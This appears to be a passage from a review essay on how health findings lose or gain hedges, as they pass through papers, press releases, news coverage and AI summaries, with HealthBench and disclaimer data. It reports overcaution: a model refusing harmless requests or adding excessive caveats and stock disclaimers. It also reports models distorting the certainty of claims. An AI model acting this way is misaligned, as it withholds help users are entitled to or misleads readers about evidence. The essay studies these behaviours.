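The studies also did not look much at writing for the public. Two of Belem and colleagues' single-sentence tasks were aimed at lay readers. News rewriting produced the most shifts for every model, while simplifying X-ray sentences for patients produced the fewest for four of the five. The simplification prompt told the models to keep all clinical information and add no interpretation, so those instructions, rather than plain language, may explain the low number of shifts. The result still shows that simplifying a text does not have to make it sound more confident.

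For now, critics can only infer that the problem extends to official advice. Guidelines hedge most where the evidence is weakest, and models strengthened the most tentative sentences most often. However, guidelines repeat their cautions in labels, rationales and remarks, so a model has several chances to pick them up. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* (2025) quotes Peters on why such changes are easy to miss. A generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until someone compares it with the original, and few people who ask a chatbot about sweeteners will check its answer against the guideline.

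## The view that exaggeration starts with scientists, press officers and journalists

Before a model restates a health finding, researchers have usually described it in a paper, a press officer at their university or the journal has turned the paper into a press release, and journalists have written stories from the release. Any of these people can drop a hedge. If they often do, some of what looks like AI exaggeration is a model accurately repeating a source that had already lost its hedges.

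Much of the evidence comes from a group at Cardiff University, which began comparing press releases and news stories with the original papers years before chatbots became popular.

### How exaggeration travels from press releases into news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They also gathered the papers behind the releases and 668 news stories that followed, and looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

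- advice more direct than any in the paper
- causal claims stronger than the paper's, where the study had found only a correlation
- claims about people that the paper did not make, where the research used animals, cells or simulations

They graded causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "sweeteners are associated with diabetes" ranks below "sweeteners might raise the risk of diabetes", followed by "can raise" and then "raises". They counted a release as exaggerated if its headline or first two sentences ranked higher than the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion. This test is lenient, because one equally strong statement in the discussion keeps a release from counting as exaggerated.

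| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, after an exaggerated release | News with it, after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Claims about people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Journalists added exaggeration in 10% to 18% of the stories that followed a press release that had none. But about 70% of the stories with an inflated causal claim followed a release that already had one, based on the rates in the table and the number of stories in each group.

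The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters might independently be led by a paper's wording to make the same mistake, but this is unlikely to explain most of the pattern, because reporters rely heavily on releases. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019) found in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* that 64% of the UK stories in this sample reused a quotation from the press release.

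Bossema and colleagues combined the UK sample with 129 Dutch press releases and 185 news stories from 2015. In both countries, only about 7% of stories had a new quotation from an independent expert. Of these stories, 13% exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 28% of the rest. That 13% was only six stories, however, and reporters who call an outside expert may be more careful anyway. New quotations in general, mostly from the study's own researchers, made no difference.

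Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility for exaggeration on scientists, who usually help draft university press releases and approve them, rather than on press officers. They also point to competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to write more in less time.

A follow-up study gives some support to the idea that scientists don't restrain exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Nature*. Scientists tend to have less say in these than in university releases, yet only 23% exaggerated advice and 21% exaggerated causal claims. But journals differ from universities in other ways, and may feel less need to compete for attention. Exaggeration in the news was still linked to exaggeration in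 the releases, with causal claims exaggerated in 80% of stories that followed an exaggerated journal release and 26% of stories that followed other releases.

### Why the result for advice did not hold up

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the university study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. When a release contained an exaggerated causal claim, 82% of news stories did too, compared with 16% when it didn't. These figures were almost the same as in the earlier study. Claims about people based on non-human research also followed the earlier pattern.

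News stories exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the press release had exaggerated it and in 60% when it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues think the problem is how exaggerated advice was defined. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer adds a reminder not to eat too much of it, the reminder is coded as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the paper, even though it makes the release more cautious. Advice may also need different wording when the audience changes from doctors to the public.

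The evidence that people inflate causal claims is solid, and three samples give consistent results on how those claims reach the news. The 40% figure for exaggerated advice is much less reliable because it counts sensible additions as well as overreach. This weakness matters here because advice is the closest of the three categories to public health guidance.

### Exaggeration in the papers themselves

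All these studies take the paper as the standard, so they don't count exaggeration that a press release copies from it. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of 168 papers with only correlational evidence made causal claims. Some large, well-controlled observational studies can support a causal conclusion, so not all of these claims were wrong.

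Bossema and colleagues cite an analysis that judged claims against the strength of the evidence instead. It covered the 50 health studies shared most online, and its reviewers thought 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the case for a causal link. By that measure, much of the exaggeration is already in the papers before a press office gets involved.

Hedges also disappear outside traditional news. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compared findings in papers with reports of them in science news and on Twitter. News reports and tweets strengthened certainty and causal claims about as often as each other, but tweets generalized findings substantially more often. Reports that made a finding more certain often made it more general too, so human writers make the same two changes that researchers have since measured in AI models.

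Some press releases still use stronger causal language than the papers they describe. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, compared paper abstracts with 61 press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. They scored each causal term from 0 ("associated") to 2 ("causes") and averaged the scores for each text. The release scored higher than the abstract in 39 of the 61 pairs.

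This method is crude. It scores words such as "effect" and "increase" as causal wherever they occur, and a single word can give a short text an extreme score. The release with the largest gap contained only one scored term. On average, the releases used firmer language than their abstracts, though eight used markedly weaker language.

Exaggeration can also be very rare. *Reporting health services research to a broader public* examined 156 publications written for a wider audience. Four made causal claims that were not in the scientific publication, and three extended the findings to other people, places or periods. So writing for the public does not by itself produce exaggeration at the rates found in university press releases.

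### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The usual excuse for cutting hedges is that reporters ignore cautious stories. The Cardiff group tested it by counting how many press releases led to at least one news story:

| Press releases | Type of claim | Covered, if exaggerated | Covered, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 59% | 52% |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal | 57% | 50% |
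| Universities, 2011 | About people | 50% | 43% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 34% | 53% |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal | 66% | 49% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 57% | 45% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal | 57% | 56% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | About people | 44% | 35% |

The only statistically clear gap is that journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than those without it. The Cardiff group concluded that there was no evidence of a benefit from exaggerating.

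That is fair for each comparison on its own, but exaggerated releases did at least slightly better in the other seven. Bratton and colleagues' replication also cites a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. A modest gain in coverage is therefore quite possible. It could come from the subject matter rather than the exaggeration, since the studies that press officers exaggerate may be more newsworthy to begin with.

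The evidence on caveats is more reassuring, since press releases that included them were not clearly less likely to get coverage. A caveat here is an explicit statement of a limit, such as a warning that the study can't show cause and effect. The 2016 study pooled 996 university and journal releases and found caveats in only about 15% of those where one would have been relevant. Among releases about correlational findings, 63% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Among releases that gave explicit advice, 48% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 56% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance.

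Caveats were rare in news stories, but stories were more likely to include one when the press release did. For causal claims, 46% of stories had a caveat when the release had one, compared with 10% when it didn't. The figures for advice were similar. Sumner and colleagues warn that this might change if every release had a caveat, since reporters may notice caveats partly because they are unusual.

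In an experiment that Bratton and colleagues recount in their replication, researchers gave trainee journalists press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and in whether there was a caveat. This design avoids the problem of newsworthy subjects attracting stronger language. Neither difference seemed to affect which stories the trainees picked. They said they chose mostly by the appeal of the topic and the size of its audience.

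Exaggeration may help a press release slightly, but nobody has shown that caveats hurt it, so there is little excuse for exaggerating or leaving caveats out.

### Signs that practice can change

The 2014 study attracted a lot of attention among press officers when it came out that December. In a 2020 study, Bratton and colleagues compared press releases from the six months afterwards with those from the same months a year earlier. They included only the 98 releases whose papers had not already made a causal claim. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% to 13%.

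The 2014 study may not have caused the fall in exaggeration. The rate for 2011, by a similar measure, was 19%, so the 2014 rate could have been unusually high. The confidence interval for the change is also wide and only just excludes no change.

In the news stories, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues show why a large improvement in press releases should produce a smaller one in news. Suppose that about 70% of stories overstate after an overstated release, and about 15% after any other. Then:

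- with 28% of releases overstated, 0.70 × 28 + 0.15 × 72 gives about 30% of stories
- with 13% of releases overstated, 0.70 × 13 + 0.15 × 87 gives about 22% of stories

Halving exaggeration in press releases reduces it in news stories by only about a quarter, because reporters add some of their own and sometimes correct exaggeration in the releases.

Animal research shows a clearer change. Between the 2011 and 2014–15 samples, the share of university press releases that presented non-human research as human fell from 36% to 21%. In the meantime, most of these universities had signed a UK agreement to mention animals when publicizing such work. Some press officers had apparently been avoiding the subject so as not to draw attention to their animal laboratories, and the exaggeration declined once they had less reason to do so.

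*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test, a randomized trial. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 draft releases. They randomly assigned each draft to receive one, both or neither of two suggested changes, which the press office could accept or reject.

One change matched the wording of the main claims to the type of study, using "may" or "linked to" for observational studies and direct wording such as "reduces" for experiments. The other change added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Drafts in the control group had only synonyms swapped, such as "drink" for "beverage".

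Adams and colleagues then checked 2,257 news stories, comparing the groups as randomized. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories where the researchers had tried to align the press release with the evidence, and in 52% where they had not. That difference is statistically significant but small. The stories' main claims matched the evidence about equally often (62% and 60%). Explicit statements about causation appeared in 15% and 10% of stories, a difference that could be due to chance.

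The result was weak partly because the control group had already improved. Among final releases on observational studies, 82% had cautious main claims without the intervention and 91% had them with it. Press offices also rejected many suggestions, including more than half of those for headlines.

The results look much stronger when grouped by what the releases finally contained:

| In the news stories | When the release had it | When the release did not |
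|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| Explicit statement about causation | 20% | under 1% |

This comparison is not randomized, so careful press offices may differ from others in ways that also affect the news. Still, a statement about causation almost never appeared in a story unless it was in the press release, so reporters probably got it from there. The trial found no loss of coverage from either change.

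The improvement in the control group is encouraging. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of press releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about causation. More than 30% of the drafts that press offices sent to Adams and colleagues had one, before the researchers suggested any changes. The offices that volunteered may have been unusually keen, but they showed that busy press officers can write careful releases that newspapers still cover.

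### How much of this models inherit

None of this research involved models, but it applies to them. If a chatbot relies on a news story that turned a correlation into a cause, even an accurate summary will repeat the mistake. Checking the summary against the story would not reveal the error. It happened two or three steps earlier, so it would be wrong to blame the model.

Scientific abstracts often contain strong wording before a model paraphrases them. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalized conclusions in only a fifth of the medical abstracts they studied, but in 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary science journals. Many of those conclusions may have been justified, but a model that repeats them will produce sweeping claims without having broadened the originals.

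Exaggeration inherited from the source can't explain the main results on models, though, because those studies compared each summary or paraphrase with the text the model received. If a press officer had already inflated a claim, Belem and colleagues' measure would include only the shift the model added. The same is true of Peters and Chin-Yee's counts of broadened claims.

Defenders of the human-chain view can make a weaker claim, that models learned to exaggerate from human writing. Peters and Chin-Yee consider this plausible and compare it to the way models learn racial and gender biases from their training text. People would then be the source of the tendency, but not of every error. A model with that tendency could still overstate a carefully hedged guideline, and better press releases would not prevent this.

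A model can also add exaggeration to what it inherits. Suppose that a third of press releases overstate their findings, and that a model then overstates a quarter of the claims that reach it intact. Half of the claims readers see would be overstated (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). These numbers are invented, and a model might sometimes restore a lost hedge by consulting the paper, but the example shows how both explanations can be true. Better press releases would help people who use chatbots, though by less than the releases improved, as they did for newspaper readers.

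For official advice, a smaller share of the exaggeration probably comes from the model's sources, because a model can often read the guideline itself rather than a press release or news story, and guideline panels have formal rules for matching words to evidence. When a model works from news coverage of a guideline instead, it may repeat changes like the one in the American College of Physicians' headline on sweeteners. The Cardiff studies covered only research papers, so they don't measure how often coverage of guidelines drops a condition or strengthens a recommendation.

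### What people would do with the same task

Sumner and colleagues found that 33% of university press releases exaggerated causal claims, counting a release only if it went beyond the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion. Belem and colleagues found that certainty shifted in 44% to 75% of model-written news sentences, but they counted any shift their judge could detect, in either direction, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

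Belem and colleagues' check on published news sentences comes closer to judging journalists and models by the same measure, though they don't treat it as a fair comparison. They argue that the models can't have reached their higher rates by copying the average journalist, and that news conventions can't explain shifts in plain paraphrases or X-ray reports. The *Journal Watch* comparison covered only expert writers.

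Belem and colleagues leave for future work a study in which people and models would rewrite the same claims under the same instructions. It would need several kinds of writers, since a press officer, a nurse drafting a leaflet and a member of the public might treat "probably" differently. They also suggest having people rewrite one another's versions in a chain, with some told to preserve the meaning and others both the meaning and the certainty.

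A health agency deciding whether to let a model draft its leaflets needs to know whether its own staff would drop as many hedges as the model does. If they would, switching to the model would make the leaflets little less accurate, and the agency needs a better check on both staff and model drafts. But if staff would drop far fewer, the model would introduce errors into advice that had been worded correctly.

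## The view that plainer and less hedged wording serves the public

People who favor plainer wording worry less about exaggeration than about advice that the public can't understand or act on. They find encouragement in several studies that directly compare models with human writers. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, looked at Cochrane's plain language summaries of 275 cancer reviews. The typical summary required about 13 years of schooling, although the American Medical Association recommends writing health information at a sixth-grade level.

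Supporters of this view argue that models can help write clearer summaries without losing accuracy, as long as people check the drafts. They also argue that too much hedging does harm, because it hides what is well established and gives people a reason to put off acting.

### A randomized trial of checked summaries

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called HIET-1, in which 465 adults read three summaries online. One randomly assigned group read summaries that experts had developed with ChatGPT, and the other read the summaries Cochrane had already published for the same three reviews. Everyone then answered ten multiple-choice questions about each summary.

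Among the 453 people in the main analysis, average scores were 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human ones. The trial was designed to show that the AI-assisted summaries were no more than 10 percentage points worse, and the confidence interval extended only about 2 points either way. Readers also trusted the two kinds of summary about equally (3.98 and 3.91 out of 5).

It is less clear whether readers understood how certain the evidence was. According to the trial's protocol, which Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, one of the ten questions was about the certainty of the evidence and another was about its main limitations. The other eight covered the topic, methods, benefits and harms, the amount of evidence and how recent it was. The overall score combines all ten answers, so it doesn't show how many people got the certainty question right.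 A 20-point gap on one question changes a ten-question average by only 2 points, so the trial could have missed a fairly large difference in how well readers understood certainty.

The experts' ratings are more informative on this point. The protocol had two experts compare every statement in each summary with the full review and check that it presented limitations and uncertainties properly. All three AI-assisted summaries met the trial's standards for quality and safety. But if one in ten summaries produced this way lost an important hedge, a sample of three would miss the problem 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

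The AI-assisted summaries were also very different from ordinary chatbot answers. The team prompted the model to state the certainty of the evidence clearly and to balance benefits and harms. Under the protocol, two experts reviewed the drafts for up to three rounds, a further expert review covered the findings and uncertainties, and a member of the public commented on clarity. The team found and corrected numerical errors before the trial began. HIET-1 therefore supports using a model with careful human checking, but doesn't show how the unchecked drafts would have performed.

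### Summaries that nobody corrected

In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 recent reviews and kept its first answers unedited, errors included. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group, who also co-authored the study, rated these summaries and the published human ones without knowing which was which.

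Assessors judged each summary separately rather than choosing between a ChatGPT summary and a human one. They thought the text good enough to submit with the review in 64% of assessments of ChatGPT's summaries and 36% of assessments of the human summaries.

The two editorial members also completed a checklist that asked whether each summary adequately described the limitations of the evidence. Of the ratings, 64% were positive for ChatGPT's summaries and 36% for the human ones, coincidentally the same percentages as before. ChatGPT still fell short in more than a third of its ratings, and matching human writers is a weak standard if most of them describe the limitations poorly.

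The comparison may also have favored ChatGPT. Its prompt followed Cochrane's guidance closely, and Ágústsdóttir and colleagues could not be sure that the human authors had done the same. Before the study, they had also checked ChatGPT's output and revised the prompt several times, because early versions led it to invent content, omit it or change its meaning. Someone who just types "summarize this" doesn't benefit from that checking. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues cite two other studies, one of which used Claude, where the content of AI summaries was not good enough, and suggest that their own longer prompt may explain the difference.

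Šuto Pavičić and colleagues tested whether simplifying a review changes its conclusion. They had GPT-4 rewrite the 275 cancer abstracts at a sixth-grade reading level, then make those versions more emotional. In a separate chat, they asked it for simpler versions without specifying a level. Readers would need 8 to 11 years of schooling to understand the rewrites, whose conclusions stayed in the same categories as the original ones.

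These categories are broad, however, and "conclusive" covers both moderate and high certainty, so a rewrite could change "probably reduces" to "reduces" and stay in the same category. The rewrites did sound more assured. Software that counts words associated with confidence and status gave the human summaries a median score of 50 and ChatGPT's versions between 67 and 80. This increase is consistent with the small upward shifts in certainty that Belem and colleagues found in paraphrases, but it doesn't prove that any hedge disappeared, because the software doesn't assess individual claims.

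Studies of simplified scan reports are encouraging too. Eastern Eye describes a University of Sheffield review of 38 studies, in which AI-simplified reports were almost twice as easy to understand as the originals and about 1% contained errors. But Belem and colleagues detected changes in certainty much more often when models simplified X-ray sentences. Both results could be right, since a doctor checking for errors might not count a slight change in confidence.

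Much of this research deals with Cochrane reviews. According to *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, their plain language summaries should present findings clearly without making specific recommendations. Public health advice does make recommendations, so these comparisons, like the studies of research papers, can't show whether a model would preserve the strength of a recommendation.

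### The harm in too many hedges

If every sentence contains "may", readers can't tell a well-established benefit from a tentative one. Under GRADE's standard wording, adding "may" to a high-certainty claim is as large an error as removing it from a low-certainty one.

Such errors could delay action. A woman who reads that folate "might be worth discussing" with a doctor may put off taking it until it is too late to protect the pregnancy. Šuto Pavičić and colleagues similarly complain that Cochrane's cancer summaries often end in ambiguous conclusions and leave patients unsure whether a treatment works. Some readers also dislike words such as "might".

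This argument is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Šuto Pavičić and colleagues did not measure whether unclear summaries led anyone to delay or refuse treatment. Some conclusions are also unclear because the evidence is unclear, and making those summaries more decisive would make them worse.

The evidence that models over-hedge is firmer. In Belem and colleagues' tests on research findings, most models weakened many of the most certain sentences and also strengthened the least certain ones. Someone who relies on such a model could therefore doubt well-supported advice too much and weak advice too little.

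Plain wording can keep its hedges. One of the standard phrases for very low certainty in *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* begins "It is unclear if", which most readers can follow. The objection to over-hedging is a good reason to remove doubt that the evidence doesn't justify, but it doesn't apply to WHO's hedges about sweeteners, because the evidence behind that advice was of low certainty.

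### How HealthBench grades uncertainty

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how models answer health questions, including ones that call for hedging. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to develop its 5,000 conversations. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty, when the situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak.

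Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring, which they used to test their own company's medical assistant. Each conversation has a list of criteria written by physicians, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A response's score is:

points for the criteria it meets ÷ total positive points available

A negative score counts as zero. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

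In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands to know the cause of a headache but refuses to give any details. A response earns 5 points for hedging appropriately and 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. The company's assistant earned all 10. It said it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little information, listed possible causes from dehydration to infection, and told the user to see a professional. Both criteria reward caution, and neither deducts points for too much of it. A critic of over-hedging might object that the assistant's opening didn't say which causes were most likely.

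Other criteria penalize a failure to be direct. In another example, a user describes a hemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The criteria are:

- 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences
- −10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help
- 7 points for mentioning fluids to support the patient's circulation
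- 8 points for recommending a specific dose of clotting factor

The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help. It earned −3 of a possible 25 points on these criteria, so its score was zero. Opponents of vague answers worry about this kind of failure because relevant information is of little use without the urgent instruction.

HealthBench provides only indirect evidence about paraphrasing, because it grades answers to questions and doesn't check them against a source. A model could omit WHO's exception for people with diabetes and lose no points, unless a physician had written a criterion about it.

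### Recent scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the following scores out of 100, after an adjustment for the length of the answers:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The Hard version of HealthBench has 1,000 difficult conversations, and the Consensus version focuses on criteria that physicians agreed on. HealthBench Professional is a newer test built around the ways clinicians use chatbots. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is near a "noise ceiling", where small differences between scores no longer mean much, so it recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress.

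On HealthBench Professional, earlier models from different companies scored about as well as doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.7 for answers written by doctors.

These scores combine many skills, so they don't show how well a model handles uncertainty. They are also averages, which can hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. That 2025 assessment predates all the models in the table.

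The length adjustment is relevant to over-hedging. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, the rate is 1.47 points for every 500 characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

On the original HealthBench, the length adjustment deducts 2.99 points per 500 characters. A model that added a 250-character disclaimer to every answer would therefore lose about 1.5 points, unless the disclaimer met enough criteria to make up for it. The adjustment discourages padding, but it deducts as much for a useful exception as for a stock warning of the same length. The exception will offset its deduction only if the physicians who wrote the criteria included it.

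### OpenAI's statements on caveats

OpenAI has publicly supported both hedging and the removal of needless caveats. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the goal for health answers as "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence". The company has physicians review sample answers for places where ChatGPT sounds too confident or should be clearer about what to do next. OpenAI estimates that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so even a small change in how often it hedges would affect many of them.

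OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or "add excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". This result comes from safety tests that include legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misunderstood topics, and it isn't specific to health. Few people would miss judgmental caveats in the answer to a harmless question, but a test for them wouldn't show whether the model had also dropped useful medical qualifiers.

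### The decline of medical disclaimers

One kind of caution has almost vanished from model answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to 17 language models, three times each. They counted answers that included a medical disclaimer and grouped the results by the year of the model:

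| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The low rate for 2025 is clearer because GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included a disclaimer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash included one in about 2% of answers.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They didn't count hedges, conditions or suggestions to consult a doctor, so their results don't show that models stopped advising people to see a doctor or became more confident about the evidence. They also used the models through programming interfaces, so they wouldn't have seen any warnings that a chatbot's website displays around its answers.

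Whether the decline is a problem depends partly on what one thinks disclaimers are for. In a related test on medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. An opponent of over-hedging could call that progress, since a more reliable model needs fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues, however, warn that people may mistake fluent answers for clinician-approved advice. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case and the likelihood of misunderstanding.

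Even the early disclaimers were often missing from answers where the specifics matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The right answer to a question about medicines often depends on the dose, the patient's other drugs or an existing illness.

### Why a disclaimer cannot replace a condition

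A disclaimer is about the speaker's reliability, so it can't replace a condition on who should follow the advice. Suppose a chatbot gives the invented paraphrase of the sweetener guideline and adds, "I'm an AI, and this isn't medical advice." A reader with diabetes still doesn't know that WHO's recommendation excludes them. A reader without diabetes, to whom the recommendation does apply, gets the same warning, so it can't help either of them decide what to do.

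The disclaimer doesn't restore the other qualifiers either. Neither reader learns that WHO's recommendation was only conditional, or that the evidence was of low certainty, so the advice can still sound too firm. If the chatbot attached the same disclaimer to advice about folate, it would cast doubt on a strong recommendation.

"Ask your doctor" is more useful, because a doctor may know about the exception. But it helps only people who see one, and some ask a chatbot instead.

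The missing condition fits in one plain sentence: "This advice doesn't cover people who already have diabetes." Readers with diabetes need that information. The sentence is about as short as the disclaimer and no harder to read, so people who want simpler health advice have no reason to object to it.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also ask whether the reader has diabetes and then give only the advice that applies. This may be the best argument for plainer answers, since a reader without diabetes would never need to see the exception. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users of ChatGPT, failed less often than older models or physicians to ask for needed context. But a model that summarizes WHO's guideline can be expected to ask about diabetes only if it has identified the exception.

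## What should count as a distortion, and how it is measured

If a reader tells a chatbot that they don't have diabetes, and it leaves out WHO's exception for people who do, its answer departs from the guideline but omits nothing that applies to the reader. Whether this counts as a distortion depends on whether researchers compare the answer with its source text, the underlying evidence, or what the reader needs to know.

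Most studies of AI summaries judge them against the source, because anyone with both texts can compare them. Singha Roy and colleagues came closer to judging against the evidence by checking each claim against everything the report cited. HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria with the user's needs in mind. The invented sweetener paraphrase fails all three standards, but other rewrites pass one and fail another.

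### Where the standards conflict

Suppose a trial found fewer cases of a birth defect among the babies of women who took folate, and a summary says that folate lowers the risk of the defect. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding counts this as an overgeneralization because the summary turns a past-tense result about the women studied into a generic. But folate's benefit is well established, so the evidence supports the generic, and a woman planning a pregnancy needs to know it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generics are warranted and that the public often wants to know what results mean for people now.

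A source can also overstate its own evidence. If an observational study concludes that diet drinks "cause" diabetes, a paraphrase that repeats "cause" matches the paper but overstates the evidence. Changing the wording to "are linked to" makes the claim more accurate, but a measure that uses the source as its standard would count the change as an error. Such overstatement may be common, given how many correlational papers in Bratton and colleagues' sample made causal claims.

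### When the source hedges too much

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page on vaccines and autism is an example of the opposite problem. For years, CDC told readers there that studies had found "no link" between the two, as Good Morning America reported. CDC replaced the page on November 19, 2025, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. In the new text, CDC said the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

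The evidence doesn't justify that much doubt. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in Pharmacy Times, said that researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people since 1998, and that there was no link between vaccines and autism. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* called the change anti-science and potentially harmful.

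"Have not ruled out" is true of almost any harm, because no study can exclude every possible effect. Voices for Vaccines' *What are the facts on autism?* compares it to asking whether pigs can fly. However long scientists watched pigs, they could, strictly speaking, report only that they had found no evidence that pigs fly. The phrase therefore gives readers no information about the particular harm, and it makes a heavily studied question look open.

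The CDC changed the page again in July 2026. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported on July 24 that the updated version still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that research led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of a link.

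A model that summarizes the CDC page could write any of these:

| Invented rewrite | Against the source | Against the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Studies have not ruled out that vaccines cause autism. | Faithful | Misleading |
| According to CDC, vaccines do not cause autism. | Wrong about CDC's position | Right about vaccines |
| CDC states that studies have not ruled out a link, but more than 40 studies have found none. | Faithful, with an addition | Accurate |

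The second rewrite is an easy mistake. IFLScience reported that the November page kept the old subheading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. In the footnote, CDC said it had kept the subheading because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. A summary that copied the subheading without the footnote would misreport CDC's position, even though the subheading is correct about vaccines.

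The third rewrite is the most useful to a parent because it separates CDC's position from the findings. But a model can't write it from the CDC page alone, and a measure that uses only the source would give the first rewrite a perfect score.

### What a summary is for

Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treat every departure from the source as an error without first settling what a summary is for. Scientists write abstracts to be brief, cautious and easy to defend, but they generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, where they have to explain why the results matter. Grawitch places summaries between the two and thinks readers expect some interpretation. In his view, the study measures fidelity to a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

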